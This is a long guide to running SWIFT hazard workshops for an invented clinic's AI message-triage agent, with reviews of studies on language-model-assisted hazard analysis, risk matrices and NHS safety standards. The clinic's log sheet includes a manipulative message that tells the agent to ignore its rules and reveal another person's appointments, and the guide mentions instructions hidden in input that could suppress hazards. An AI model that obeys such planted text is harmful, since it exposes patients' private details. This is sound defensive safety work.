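- MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics that attackers use against AI systems.
- The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm that has already happened or nearly happened.
- ISO/IEC 23894 is an international standard from 2023 on managing AI risk, with an annex of risk sources such as lack of transparency and a complex environment.

Most of these entries are too general to prompt anyone, so each one needs rewriting as a question about the deployment before a leader reads it out. Many won't apply. The prompts in the table show what a typical entry might become.

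| Source | What it omits | A possible prompt for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Repository | How a general risk would arise in a particular workplace | Who still reads the messages that the agent didn't flag? |
| MITRE ATLAS | Accidents and honest mistakes, where there is no attacker | What if a message contains text meant to change the agent's behaviour? |
| AI Incident Database | Events that nobody reported, and events that haven't happened yet | What if the agent invents a clinic rule and a patient acts on it? |
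| ISO/IEC 23894 | Much of what is specific to general-purpose models, since its focus is on narrower systems | Can anyone find out afterwards why the agent treated a message as routine? |

The omissions in the incident database are particularly easy to overlook because a long list of real events looks like a fair sample of what can go wrong. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such databases rely largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones. A newspaper might print the exchange if the clinic's agent insulted a patient, but if a patient with chest pain never got an answer, his family might never learn that software had read his message.

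Risk classifications have a similar drawback. Koessler and Schuett recommend them for reducing blind spots, but caution that a classification can seem complete when there is little data behind it. None of the four sources includes the fact that the clinic's nurse goes home at five. The standard recommends looking beyond lists, to incident reports on similar systems, usability studies and interviews with experts.

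Local knowledge matters most for human error. The ministry considers that category too broad for any checklist written in advance, and wants someone to analyse the situation first, including staffing, workload, training and shift patterns. At the clinic, the leader could spend a morning beside the nurse and note each shortcut and interruption. That would probably produce better prompts than more time searching the databases.

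*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) shows how labels can make a long list easier to use. It defines an AI hazard as an underlying cause that stops a system from doing its intended job, and gives each hazard three labels. The first is the stage of the system's life at which the hazard arises: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, or monitoring and maintenance. The second is whether the hazard is technical, socio-technical or procedural, which affects how people can measure and treat it. The third is whether it concerns only the AI software or the wider application around it, which indicates who should deal with it.

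Their list begins with inadequate specification of the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. They label it procedural and place it at every stage except modelling. They also assign it to the wider application, where a more diverse group, including domain experts, should deal with it. For the clinic, the question could be "Which messages was the agent never meant to handle?" A receptionist might mention messages from children.

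The clinic could also use the labels to identify entries that others need to handle. A clinic that buys its agent can do little about overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to its training examples, so it would raise that entry in a letter to the supplier. Schnitzer and colleagues built their initial list around an industrial case from power grids. The list mainly covers deep neural networks as engineers used them before language-model agents became common, so it is more useful as a pattern for organising a checklist than as a source of what-if prompts about an agent.

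A checklist should be short, because the team repeats it for each section of the system. With ten categories, six prompts in each and the clinic's four sections, the team would hear 240 prompts. At one minute each, that would take four hours, not counting time for answers. The leader can avoid this by using each prompt only in the sections where it could matter.

### Language models as a source of questions

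A language model can quickly produce a hundred what-if questions, but they may not be worth reading. In an early experiment, Diemert and Weber (*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, 2023) had a human analyst chat with ChatGPT about possible causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. Siddique reports that 64 per cent of the responses contained useful information. He also summarises later studies with less encouraging results. When researchers had four leading models carry out HAZOP, between 19 and 37 per cent of the scenarios made sense. In a study of STPA, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 had generated.

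In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to apply a modified form of STPA to a deliberately harmless example, an assistant that recommends walking trails. They started with the people the assistant could affect and identified 20 groups, including indirectly affected ones such as local businesses. For each group they listed what it values and could therefore lose, which produced 145 losses. They then asked what conditions could lead to each loss and got 1,159 hazards, about 8 per loss. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

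Merging similar hazards, with the model's help and under human supervision, then left only 50 distinct ones, so the model had produced an average of 23 versions of each. Some of the 50 are not strictly hazards. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing means of monitoring. Others are useful, such as the possibility that the assistant recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions.

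Hong and colleagues say that they would not have anticipated many of these hazards without the systematic analysis. Their position paper has only one worked example, and they did not compare their list with one from safety experts, so hazards that were new to these three software researchers might have been familiar to a park ranger. They also admit that some of the harms are minor or far-fetched and that the analysis quickly became unmanageable. A SWIFT leader can still follow their order and ask a model first who could suffer and then how, which is likely to produce questions about people the team has forgotten.

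Researchers at Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute for safe software systems, have tried to make the output easier to check. *Bridging the economic safety gap* (Beck, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) presented a proof-of-concept assistant for hazard analysis and risk assessment and reported initial gains in efficiency. The institute describes the current version in *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*. An engineer provides a short description of the system, and the tool uses it to list what the system should do. The engineer corrects this list before the tool generates any hazards. The tool then uses categories from safety standards to propose hazards in a fixed format, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant items. Finally, the tool makes a first estimate of how severe and how likely each harm would be.

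The institute has applied its approach to a collaborative assembly process where a person works with a robotic arm while a mobile robot delivers parts. A conference abstract from the same project, SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, covers a limited case in collaborative manufacturing. The structured method identified hazards better than an ordinary language model and took less of the experts' time than a traditional workshop, but its list was less complete than the one experts produced alone. The abstract gives no figures for these differences. The shortfall in completeness is still notable because it was reported by developers with an interest in the tool.

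### Whether the models add hazards or repeat them

Two 2026 studies of radiotherapy give a better idea of what is new in such output, because radiotherapy departments have used FMEA for years and have long lists of known failure modes.

Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*, collected 728 failure modes from ten earlier analyses and reduced them to 419 distinct ones. They put these in an online database with a form for submitting new ones and a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In a feasibility study, they tested the chatbot on seven questions, four about preventing a failure and three about past incidents. All seven answers were partly correct but contained invented details. For example, when asked what to do if staff fail to report a patient's pacemaker, the chatbot gave sensible advice about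 checklists and alerts but attributed it to the wrong sections of a professional guideline.

In a survey, 51 radiotherapy professionals from 11 European countries gave the chatbot a median score of 4 out of 5 for effectiveness. They had volunteered through professional networks and social media, so they may have been unusually interested. Compared with the results of the seven tests, their score suggests that users can be satisfied with answers that contain errors. Users also submitted 14 further failure modes, several of which were missing from the database, such as scheduling two kinds of radiotherapy for the same patient on the same day. All the additions that Sarchosoglou and colleagues report came from people, but none of the seven test questions asked the chatbot for new failure modes, so the study can't show whether it would have found any.

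Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, studied the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web-based system that outlines organs and tumours on scans and plans the treatment automatically. Experts had already analysed it twice, finding 68 failure modes in one part of it and later 290 in the whole workflow. Physicists, software developers and quality engineers, each with at least three years' experience of the system, then used one of four language models to look for more.

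The models generated 190 candidates. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, leaving 79 (about 42 per cent) that it considered new. It then scored each of these from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number. Only 3 of the 79 exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study, and all three concerned unclear responsibility. The highest score, 8 × 5 × 9 = 360, was for staff skipping a quality check because they think the software or a colleague has done it.

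Nair and colleagues concede that this resembles a failure mode from the earlier analysis, in which staff also failed to do a necessary check. They count it as new because the cause is confusion about roles rather than excessive trust in automation. That distinction could matter when choosing a safeguard, but it makes the most important discovery look more like a refinement. It is also unclear how many candidates exactly repeated failure modes from the earlier analyses. The team removed these repetitions, but any there were must be among the 44 unsuitable candidates and 67 duplicates, which account for every rejection.

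The study also does not show how much the models contributed, because the participants guided them through several rounds of questions and some supplied the system's user manual. The same experts might have found new failure modes in another afternoon without a chatbot. Still, 79 is a substantial number of additions for a system that experts had already analysed twice, and two groups of clinical users in South Africa considered several of the highest-scoring ones plausible. Language models therefore seem able to add hazards to a team's list, although most are low-risk and some are more detailed descriptions of known problems. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

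The models were much worse at judging importance. They gave the 79 failure modes an average risk priority number of 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because the models overestimated severity and the difficulty of detection. A SWIFT leader should therefore use a model to suggest questions but have the team do the ranking.

A test of a model should not use a well-known accident or a textbook example, because the model may have seen the published analysis during training and reproduce it. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which deals with medical devices, recommends non-public or newly built cases partly for this reason. It also warns that the hazards a model identifies may be plausible but poorly supported by facts about the actual device.

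### When to bring in the model's questions

A model's list should come out at the same point as the checklist, after the team's own brainstorm. Siddique uses a simple calculation to show why the order could matter. Suppose that an engineer working alone would find 85 per cent of the safety issues in a system and an AI model 65 per cent. If the engineer starts from the model's list, three effects reduce the chance of finding what it missed. The list narrows the engineer's view (a factor of 0.8), checking it leaves only 30 per cent of the effort for independent search (0.3), and the engineer drops some good ideas because the model didn't have them (0.7). Together these leave 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168 of the engineer's ability. If managers also cut the time by 40 per cent because the model is so fast, the combined result is

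0.65 + 0.35 × (0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68.

The engineer and the model together would find 68 per cent of the issues, fewer than the engineer alone. If the engineer works first and then asks the model for gaps, the calculation starts from 0.85. The model finds some of the remaining 15 per cent, though the engineer's list narrows its search (0.7) and the engineer accepts only some of its suggestions (0.7):

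0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90.

These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in real safety work. The comparison is also uneven, because Siddique states that time pressure can affect the engineer's first pass too but leaves it out of the second calculation. With the same 40 per cent cut, the engineer alone would find only 51 per cent, and the total would be about 67 per cent, no better than starting from the model's list. Even on these assumptions, having the engineer work first helps only if the team keeps its full time, and a leader who expects the model to shorten the workshop would lose the benefit.

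For the clinic, the leader could give a model the written description of the deployment and ask for questions one category at a time, each with the line of the description it depends on. The leader can then quickly discard a question about medical records, which the agent can't see. Before the workshop, the leader adds the remaining questions to the checklist and marks them as the model's, so that the team members can later see how many they had already thought of.

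The leader should be careful about what else goes into the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents the hazards that an AI tool for hazard analysis identified in itself. One is that instructions hidden in the input could change the scope of the analysis or suppress a hazard. Another is that details from an earlier analysis of a different system could carry over into the current one. Real patient messages could contain such instructions, and entering them would also share private information with another supplier. Invented messages avoid both problems, and using a fresh session for each study reduces the risk of mixing details from two systems.

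## Running the session and keeping the log

A session begins with a short explanation of the method and the section of the system under study. The recorder enters the section's purpose and normal conditions at the top of the log sheet. The team should agree on these conditions before asking what-if questions, because each question describes a departure from them. In the UK Ministry of Defence's fuel-transfer study, the header gives the purpose (moving fuel from the tanker to the ship's tank), the pressure, the flow rate and the tank sizes. For the invented clinic's section on urgent messages, the purpose could be "A qualified person acts on every urgent message in time to help the patient". The normal conditions would be 400 messages a day, about 8 of them urgent, with the nurse on duty until five.

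The leader then asks what the team already knows. The ministry's list of topics includes the hazards of the activity, previous incidents, existing controls, what would happen if those controls failed, and the layout of the site. At the clinic, "layout" might mean where a flag appears on the nurse's screen. The leader sums up the answers, and the team reviews them after the last category to see what it would change.

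### Collecting the questions, then answering them

Next the leader names a question category, such as mistakes by staff and patients, and either invites what-if questions or offers the first one. The recorder writes down each question, and nobody answers it yet. The ministry allows teams to answer as they go but advises against it, because stopping to answer can make people forget a question or never ask it.

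Suppose a receptionist asks, "What if a patient plays down his chest pain?" The IT worker has tested messages like that and wants to report the results. If he does, the team may spend ten minutes on the wording of symptoms, and the nurse may forget that she was going to ask about flags that arrive after she goes home. It is better for the recorder to write "IT has test results" beside the question and for the team to move on.

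When the team runs out of ideas, the leader reads out any checklist prompts that nobody has raised. The recorder reads the questions back, one at a time, only after the leader has finished. For each question, the team works out how the agent, the connected software and the clinic as a whole would respond, what harm could follow, and whether the safeguards are good enough. If they are, the team goes on to the next question.

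Answering a question often takes several people. For example, someone might ask, "What if the agent flags an urgent message at ten past five on a Friday?" The supplier's engineer says the flag would arrive within a minute, but the nurse says she would not see it until Monday. A receptionist adds that nobody answers the telephone after five either, and the patient representative says he would take the automatic acknowledgement to mean that somebody had read his message.

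The leader can save time by starting with the questions that have the worst consequences, because a broad recommendation for one question might also cover others. For example, a recommendation about the Friday flag might also cover a flag that arrives while the nurse is ill. The ministry suggests this shortcut but still wants the team to consider every question on the list.

After the last category, the leader asks whether anything else comes to mind. Some hazards don't fit any category, and people may think of others only after hearing the whole discussion. At the clinic, a receptionist might mention that patients sometimes send a photograph of a rash without any text, and that she doesn't know what the agent does with it. The team answers this like any other question, then moves on to the next section of the system.

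### Judging the safeguards

Showing that a safeguard would work in the case under discussion is much harder than naming it. *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards* (White, 2019) gives an example from a hospital. A consultant enters the right prescription, but an error in the prescribing software changes it to a different drug. The pharmacist prepares the drug shown on the screen, one nurse checks it against the prescription, and another gives it to the patient. A log sheet could list all three as safeguards, but although they do their jobs correctly, none of them can find the error because they all rely on the same wrong prescription.

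The clinic would have the same problem if its nurse checked the agent's decisions by reading summaries the agent wrote, so a useful check has to start from the patient's own words.

The timing of a safeguard also matters. The receptionist's Friday sample of 20 replies may help the clinic find a pattern of errors, but it can't protect a patient whose urgent message the agent misses on Friday evening, because the next sample is a week away.

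The recorder should write down what a safeguard does and when, not just its name. If the team doesn't know whether a safeguard works, the recorder should note that in the cell, and the team can recommend finding out.

### The clinic's log sheet

These eight rows come from the invented clinic's log sheet.

| What if? | Consequences | Safeguards | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient writes on Friday evening that he has "a bit of tightness" in his chest, and the agent treats the message as routine | He waits for an appointment and could die of a heart attack; nobody at the clinic knows that he wrote | The agent's instructions list chest symptoms; the nurse looks through unflagged messages on weekdays when she has time | R1. Nothing reliable catches an urgent message that the agent misses. Make sure that a check independent of the agent finds it in time to help the patient. |
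| The supplier changes the model without telling the clinic, and the agent starts missing urgent messages | Several patients could die before anyone notices | The supplier has promised 14 days' notice of a new version | R2. The clinic learns of a change only if the supplier reports it. Make sure that the clinic can detect a change in the agent's behaviour for itself within a day. |
| The nurse stops looking through unflagged messages because she hardly ever finds anything | Nobody reads the urgent messages that the agent misses | None | R3. The second reading depends on one person's habit. Make sure that it continues and that the manager finds out if it stops. |
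| A man writes in his ex-wife's name and tells the agent to ignore its rules and list her appointments | He learns where and when to find her | The agent's instructions tell it to keep appointments private | R4. Only the model's compliance protects this information. Make sure that no wording in a message can obtain another person's details. |
| The supplier's servers fail from nine until two on a Monday | About 200 messages wait, perhaps 4 of them urgent | The receptionists answer messages by hand | R5. Two receptionists would need the full five hours to answer 200 messages. Make sure that a person finds the urgent ones within half an hour. |
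| The appointment software saves a booking but reports an error, and the agent books again | Other patients have to wait longer for an appointment | A receptionist deletes duplicates when she notices them | R6. Duplicates block appointments until somebody notices. Make sure that one request leads to only one booking. |
| The agent tries to cancel an appointment | None; the patient keeps the appointment | The appointment software refuses the request | (blank) |
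| A patient sends a photograph of an infected wound without any text | The infection gets worse before anyone sees the picture | None known | R7. Nobody knows what the agent does with pictures. Find out, and make sure that a person sees each one the same day or the patient learns at once that nobody will. |

The recorder should note when one row of the log depends on another. For example, the chest-pain row lists the nurse's habit of looking through unflagged messages as a safeguard against a missed message, but another row covers what happens if she stops doing this. Someone who read only the chest-pain row would overestimate how well the patient is protected.

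### Stating the problem without fixing the solution

The ministry wants each recommendation to briefly describe the hazard, what the organisation currently relies on to prevent it, and what a solution must achieve. The team should leave the details to the people who will design the change. It can record ideas for a solution, as long as managers don't treat any of them as binding or as the only option.

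For the flag that arrives at ten past five on a Friday, a team might be tempted to write "Give the nurse a work phone". That would put one person on call every evening, and the problem would return whenever she went on holiday. A better recommendation would be:

> An urgent message that the agent flags after five on a Friday could go unread until Monday. The clinic relies on the nurse to see every flag before she leaves. A qualified person must act on each urgent message within an hour, at any time of the week, or the patient must be told immediately that nobody will and where to get help.

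The manager could meet this objective with an on-call rota, an agreement with an out-of-hours service, or a message form that closes at five and gives an emergency number. These have very different costs, and the SWIFT team doesn't have to choose between them. The one-hour limit also makes it possible to test the chosen solution, which an objective such as "improve human oversight" would not.

The ministry's sample log only partly follows this advice. The recommendation for a ruptured fuel hose is to provide actuated valves on both ships so that the crew can quickly cut off the fuel, which states an objective but also chooses the equipment. The recommendation for a ship that has to manoeuvre in an emergency is closer to the guidance. It is to review the hose connections and change them if necessary, so that the crew can disconnect them quickly.

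White points out that a new control may create new hazards or affect existing ones. If the clinic responded to R1 by telling the agent to flag every message that mentions pain, the nurse might get 80 flags a day and spend 160 minutes on them, at two minutes each. The clinic would probably catch this by asking a few what-if questions before making the change.

### Ranking the rows

The four standard columns contain no scores, so a team that wants to rank its findings has to add them. The usual method is a risk matrix, which scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 each and multiplies the two scores. RDaSH's *Risk Matrix* (2023), from an NHS trust in the north of England, recommends basing the likelihood score on frequency whenever one can be identified.

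The severity scale below comes from Smith's slides for the Irish health service and takes into account how many patients are affected. The death of one patient is "major" and the death of several is "extreme". Inconvenience to one patient is "negligible" and inconvenience to several is "minor". The likelihood scale and the positions of the clinic's eight rows are invented.

| Likelihood of the harm | 1 Negligible | 2 Minor | 3 Moderate | 4 Major | 5 Extreme |
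|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: at least weekly | 5 | 10: duplicate bookings | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4: at least monthly, but not weekly | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: at least yearly, but not monthly | 3 | 6 | 9: photograph of a wound | 12: urgent message read as routine; nurse stops checking | 15 |
| 2: at least once in ten years, but not yearly | 2 | 4 | 6: manipulative message | 8: supplier outage | 10: silent model update |
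| 1: less than once in ten years | 1: attempted cancellation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Smith treats any score of 10 or more as unacceptable, meaning the organisation must eliminate or control the hazard. Scores from 6 to 9 are undesirable, and acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. Scores from 3 to 5 are tolerable on the same condition, and a score of 1 or 2 requires no action.

Teams can easily make the mistake of rating the likelihood of the what-if event instead of the likelihood of the harm. Suppose the agent misses one urgent message a week, or 52 a year, and one miss in 50 ends in death or permanent injury. The event would get a 5 for likelihood, but the harm happens about once a year, so it gets a 3. With a severity of 4, the correct score is 3 × 4 = 12, not 5 × 4 = 20.

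The matrix also gives very different hazards the same score. Duplicate bookings score 5 × 2 = 10, and a silent model update scores 2 × 5 = 10. Suppose duplicates occur once a week and inconvenience three patients each time, while an update that makes the agent miss urgent messages occurs once in five years and kills three. Over ten years, the duplicates inconvenience 1,560 patients and the updates kill 6. These totals are equally bad only if one death counts the same as 260 inconvenienced patients, which few people would accept.

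This happens because the scores are only ranks. Moving from 2 to 5 on the likelihood scale multiplies the score by 2.5, but in this example it multiplies the frequency by 260. The shipping formula R = F × S avoids the problem by using actual frequencies and an explicit weight for each kind of injury, provided someone can supply them.

The scores also depend on how finely a team divides its questions. If the clinic's team replaced the question about missed urgent messages with five questions, for chest pain, stroke and so on, each harm might happen about once in five years. Each row would score 2 × 4 = 8. The log would contain five "undesirable" rows instead of one "unacceptable" row, although the risk to patients would be the same.

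### Why likelihood is often a guess

The clinic can count outages and duplicate bookings, so it has some basis for rating them. It usually doesn't have a reliable frequency for an agent's mistakes in judgement.

Testing gives only a rough estimate of how many urgent messages the agent will miss. If the IT worker sends the agent 300 invented urgent messages, an agent that misses 1 per cent of them on average would still flag all 300 about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The clinic gets about 2,080 urgent messages a year, so a perfect test result is compatible with anything from no misses to about 21 a year. This range applies only if the invented messages resemble real ones and the model stays the same.

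A record without incidents may also be weak evidence that the agent is working correctly. If the agent misreads one urgent message every week, the Friday sample has about a 1 per cent chance of including that week's mistake. The chance that the samples include none of the year's 52 mistakes is 0.99⁵², or about 59 per cent.

How often people send an agent manipulative messages depends on what they want from it and whether they know how to get it. Once somebody posts a trick that works, last year's count becomes a poor guide to future frequency.

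A small difference in such a guess can change the decision. If one miss in 100 ended in death or permanent injury, instead of one in 50, the likelihood of that harm would fall from 3 to 2 and the score from 12 to 8. The score for the silent update is even more sensitive. If the team decides that the update would cause deaths less than once in ten years, the score drops from 10 to 5, moving it from "unacceptable" to "tolerable" in one step. Nobody at the clinic has ever seen such an update, so the team has no evidence for either rating.

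The team can still use the matrix to start a discussion, with a few precautions. It should record both numbers as well as their product, and note whether each likelihood comes from a count, a test or a guess. Hazards that could kill someone deserve attention first, whatever their product. When people disagree about a likelihood, the log should show the range of estimates.

### Owners, dates and the hazard log

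After the session, the team ranks its recommendations for management, and the organisation tracks each one until it is complete. The ministry makes a member of the team responsible for explaining the hazards to management and moving the recommendations forward. Each recommendation also needs an owner, a date, and a criterion for completion. For R2, the owner could be the IT worker and the date 30 November, and the work could count as complete once the clinic detects a deliberately altered agent within a day in a trial. The manager also has to decide what happens until then, because setting a date doesn't make an unacceptable risk acceptable in the meantime.

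Smith gives organisations three options for an unacceptable risk: treat it, transfer it or terminate the activity. The clinic could improve its checks, pay an out-of-hours service to handle evening messages, or stop the agent from answering anything that mentions a symptom. Smith also recommends keeping a risk open until the organisation has minimised it, and rating it again after each change.

White says that the new rating should describe the risk after the organisation has introduced the extra controls and shown that they work. He adds that health IT hazards are generally difficult to make less severe, so most controls reduce their likelihood. The new rating may therefore depend on another guess about likelihood. The *Clinical Safety Case Report* for the NHS's Personalised Care and Support Plan puts a revised rating beside each "proposed mitigation". The log should label the lower rating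 as a forecast when the mitigation is only a proposal.

These results go into the hazard log, which people will consult long after the session. Entries should make sense to somebody who wasn't there, but many don't. White examined 54 hazard descriptions from logs that health organisations and manufacturers had submitted to NHS Digital. Of these, 20 described a cause, 27 an effect and 2 both, but none stated the harm to a patient. When he also read the hazard name and clinical impact fields, he found the harm in only 2 of the 54. He deliberately read the entries without the accompanying safety reports, which may have explained more, but a hazard log should be clear without them.

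White's remedy is to describe each hazard in four steps: cause, effect, hazard and harm. He uses "hazard" in a narrow sense, for the point where the problem reaches the patient's care. The clinic's first row would become:

- **Cause:** A patient plays down his chest pain, and the agent doesn't recognise the wording as urgent.
- **Effect:** The agent sends a routine reply and raises no flag.
- **Hazard:** The patient gets no treatment for a heart attack over the weekend.
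- **Harm:** He dies or suffers permanent heart damage.

The safeguards column causes trouble in hazard logs too. According to Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 6* (2025), a consultancy's commentary on the NHS standards, organisations fill in "existing controls" very differently because the standard doesn't define the term. One organisation might include a feature that the supplier plans to add next month, while another lists only what works today, so their initial risk ratings would mean different things. The clinic can avoid this by recording the date each safeguard came into use.

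### Using the log under DCB0160

In England, a hazard log is also part of an official process for managing clinical risk in health IT. The NHS standard DCB0160 applies to care organisations that deploy and use health IT, and its companion, DCB0129, applies to manufacturers. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the current version of DCB0160 is 3.2, which dates from 2018.

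NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* lists SWIFT among the hazard identification methods that the standards describe. The NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, which covers referrals from the NHS's non-emergency medical helpline, describes hazard workshops that used SWIFT, the first in November 2021. For each hazard, the team recorded a description, the consequences for patients, the causes, the existing controls, a risk rating and suggestions for further mitigation. Apart from the rating and the causes, these fields closely match the four columns of a SWIFT log sheet.

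If the invented clinic were an English general practice, it would start by asking the supplier for its DCB0129 documents. It would then make its own assessment, because the supplier can't know that the nurse goes home at five. A clinical safety officer has to oversee the work. The officer must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. NHS England suggests that a practice without one ask its commissioning organisation or primary care network for advice. Regional bodies may help with the assessment, but the practice remains responsible for operating the system safely.

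Since July 2025, the law has allowed NHS information standards to impose a duty to comply, and since February 2026 it has allowed them to cover IT providers too. However, NHS England says that organisations must still only "have regard to" the existing versions of the two standards. The NHS gives stricter practical advice, telling organisations not to adopt a digital technology that fails to meet the standards.

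DCB0160 gives a clinic a process but little help with AI. NHS England says the current standards don't adequately address the new kinds of risk that AI presents. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them named AI governance among the gaps. They also wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes into use. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a public consultation on the standards, and NHS England intends to publish a response setting out its approach to revising them. Until then, a clinic has to add AI-specific details to its log itself, such as the model version and the date of the agent's instructions.

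NHS Digital's *Clinical Safety documentation* also includes a generic hazard log for online and video consultation tools. It is based on experience with similar systems and covers normal operation as well as faults, but NHS Digital offers it only for reference and doesn't consider it definitive. After the session, the clinic's leader could compare it with the team's log and follow up anything missing from the team's log.

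### When to reopen the study

Some changes to the hazard log happen before the system goes into use. eHealth Ireland's *Digital Clinical Safety Hazard Assessment Guide* recommends reviewing the log after broad consultation, and reviewing the mitigations again while the organisation finalises its operating procedures. A safeguard that seemed reasonable in the workshop may prove impractical when someone has to write instructions for it.

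After that, the team should reopen any row in the log that depends on something that has changed. The clinic's list might look like this.

| Change | Example | Rows to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier announces a replacement in 14 days | All rows that rely on the agent recognising or refusing something |
| New tool or permission | The agent gains the ability to cancel appointments | The attempted cancellation, which no longer has a safeguard |
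| New group of users | Parents start writing about their children | Missed urgent messages, because the symptom list was for adults |
| Incident or near miss | A patient complains on Monday that nobody answered his message about chest pain | The row that describes it, and any others with the same safeguards |
| Change in the surrounding work | The nurse starts working three days a week | All rows that mention the nurse |

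The row about cancellations shows why a log should include hazards that need no action. If the team had left it out because the appointment software already refused such requests, nobody would have a written reason to object when the clinic later relaxed that limit.

A silent model update gives no such warning, so the clinic has to look for signs of it. The weekly number of flags is easy to count, but it fluctuates. If an average of 40 urgent messages arrive each week, independently of each other, and the agent flags exactly those, the count would fall between about 28 and 52 in 95 weeks out of 100. A drop to 20 would clearly justify reopening the study. But if the agent began to miss one urgent message every day, the average would fall only to 35, which is well within the normal range. To detect smaller changes, the clinic could send the agent the same set of invented messages every morning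 and compare the results.

A mistake by the clinic's agent may also be happening in every other practice that uses the same product. NHS England wants practices to report incidents to the manufacturer, the responsible commissioner and the national service for learning from patient safety events.

### How sessions go wrong

SWIFT leaders may take part in the discussion, so they can easily dominate it. White cites earlier work that found that the quality of a SWIFT analysis depends heavily on the facilitator's competence. The recorder can make the problem visible by putting the asker's initials beside each question. If 40 of 60 questions come from the leader and 2 from the nurse, the log mostly reflects one person's view. Another sign is that the questions all concern the leader's own field, such as software faults, while staff who asked no questions appear repeatedly in the safeguards column.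 The leader can start the next category by asking each person in turn for questions and speaking last.

If a team hears the checklist too early, its log tends to follow the checklist's order and wording, with one question for each prompt. The questions could also apply to almost any organisation. "What if there is bias in the training data?" might come from any list of AI risks, whereas "What if people who write in broken English get shorter replies?" probably comes from someone who has read the replies. The team should repeat the brainstorm for that category, if possible with people who haven't seen the list.

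A team that assumes its safeguards work fills the safeguards column with the same few entries, such as "staff training", "human oversight" and "supplier testing", and leaves most of the recommendation cells blank. The leader can pick the most common safeguard and ask what would happen in all those rows if it failed. If the nurse's second reading appears in 12 of the clinic's rows, one busy week could weaken the protection in all 12. The leader should also ask when somebody last saw the safeguard work, and record the answer.

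Time is another common problem. The same work that White cites on facilitators also warns that an unstructured workshop can spend a lot of time on trivial issues. The log then has long entries in the first categories and a few hurried ones in the last. If the clinic's team wrote 25 rows about mistakes by staff and patients but only 2 about shutting the agent off, it probably ran short of time late in the afternoon. The leader should schedule another session for the neglected categories instead of taking the short list as a sign that they pose few risks.

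## How many of the hazards one workshop finds

Even a well-run session misses some hazards, and the log sheet doesn't show how many. The best evidence comes from Potts and colleagues, who had two groups examine the same anticoagulation service on the same day. One group used SWIFT and the other HFMEA, the healthcare version of FMEA. The results suggest that each group found only about a third of the hazards in the part of the service it examined.

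### Two groups, one service

The service looks after people in north London who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They visit a clinic every six to eight weeks for a blood test to measure their INR, which shows how readily their blood clots. A pharmacist then sets the next dose using decision-support software.

Both groups had five members, mostly pharmacists, with the same mix of jobs. The groups shared no members, and nobody had used a method of this kind before. The same facilitators ran both sessions, starting with SWIFT. They also used the same diagram, which divided the work into seven steps, from obtaining a list of patients to ending the appointment. SWIFT took two hours and HFMEA took six, including half an hour for lunch.

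Both groups went through the diagram step by step. In the SWIFT session, the facilitators asked what would happen if a step went wrong, for example if nobody obtained the patient list. The HFMEA group also scored each failure for likelihood and severity and decided which ones needed further analysis. Because the SWIFT questions followed the diagram instead of broad categories, the trial can't show how much the categories would have helped.

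The SWIFT group identified 61 risks and the HFMEA group identified 72. Two researchers compared the lists independently, and at first they agreed only moderately on which risks matched (a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Many pairs of risks partly overlapped. For example, one group recorded that staff might not know about a patient's transport needs, while the other recorded that they might not know about special requirements in general. The researchers added a category for partial matches and settled their disagreements by discussion.

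Of SWIFT's 61 risks, 17 had a full match on the HFMEA list, 11 had a partial match and 33 had none. Of HFMEA's 72 risks, 16 had a full match on the SWIFT list, 14 had a partial match and 42 had none. The match counts differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other recorded as a single item.

The overlap varied widely between steps. For obtaining the INR, a blood test, the SWIFT and HFMEA groups each found five risks, four of which matched. For scheduling an appointment, SWIFT found five and HFMEA found 13, and none fully matched. This may be because a blood test has fewer ways to go wrong than an appointment system.

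SWIFT did worst on the hazards that the HFMEA group considered most serious. The last row of this table gives the totals minus the published figures for the other two rows.

| HFMEA group's decision | Hazards | Full match in SWIFT | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse further, highest risk rating | 12 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Analyse further, lower rating | 30 | 8 | 3 | 19 |
| No further analysis | 30 | 8 | 6 | 16 |

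If a partial match counts as half, SWIFT found 21 per cent of the hazards in the top row, 32 per cent in the middle row and 37 per cent in the bottom row. The top row has only 12 hazards, so this trend could be due to chance. Five of the 12 were partial matches, including staff failing to understand the limitations of the decision-support algorithm, which is probably the closest the study comes to a hazard of an AI deployment. The seven with no match included recording the wrong dose and losing track of patients who miss an appointment.

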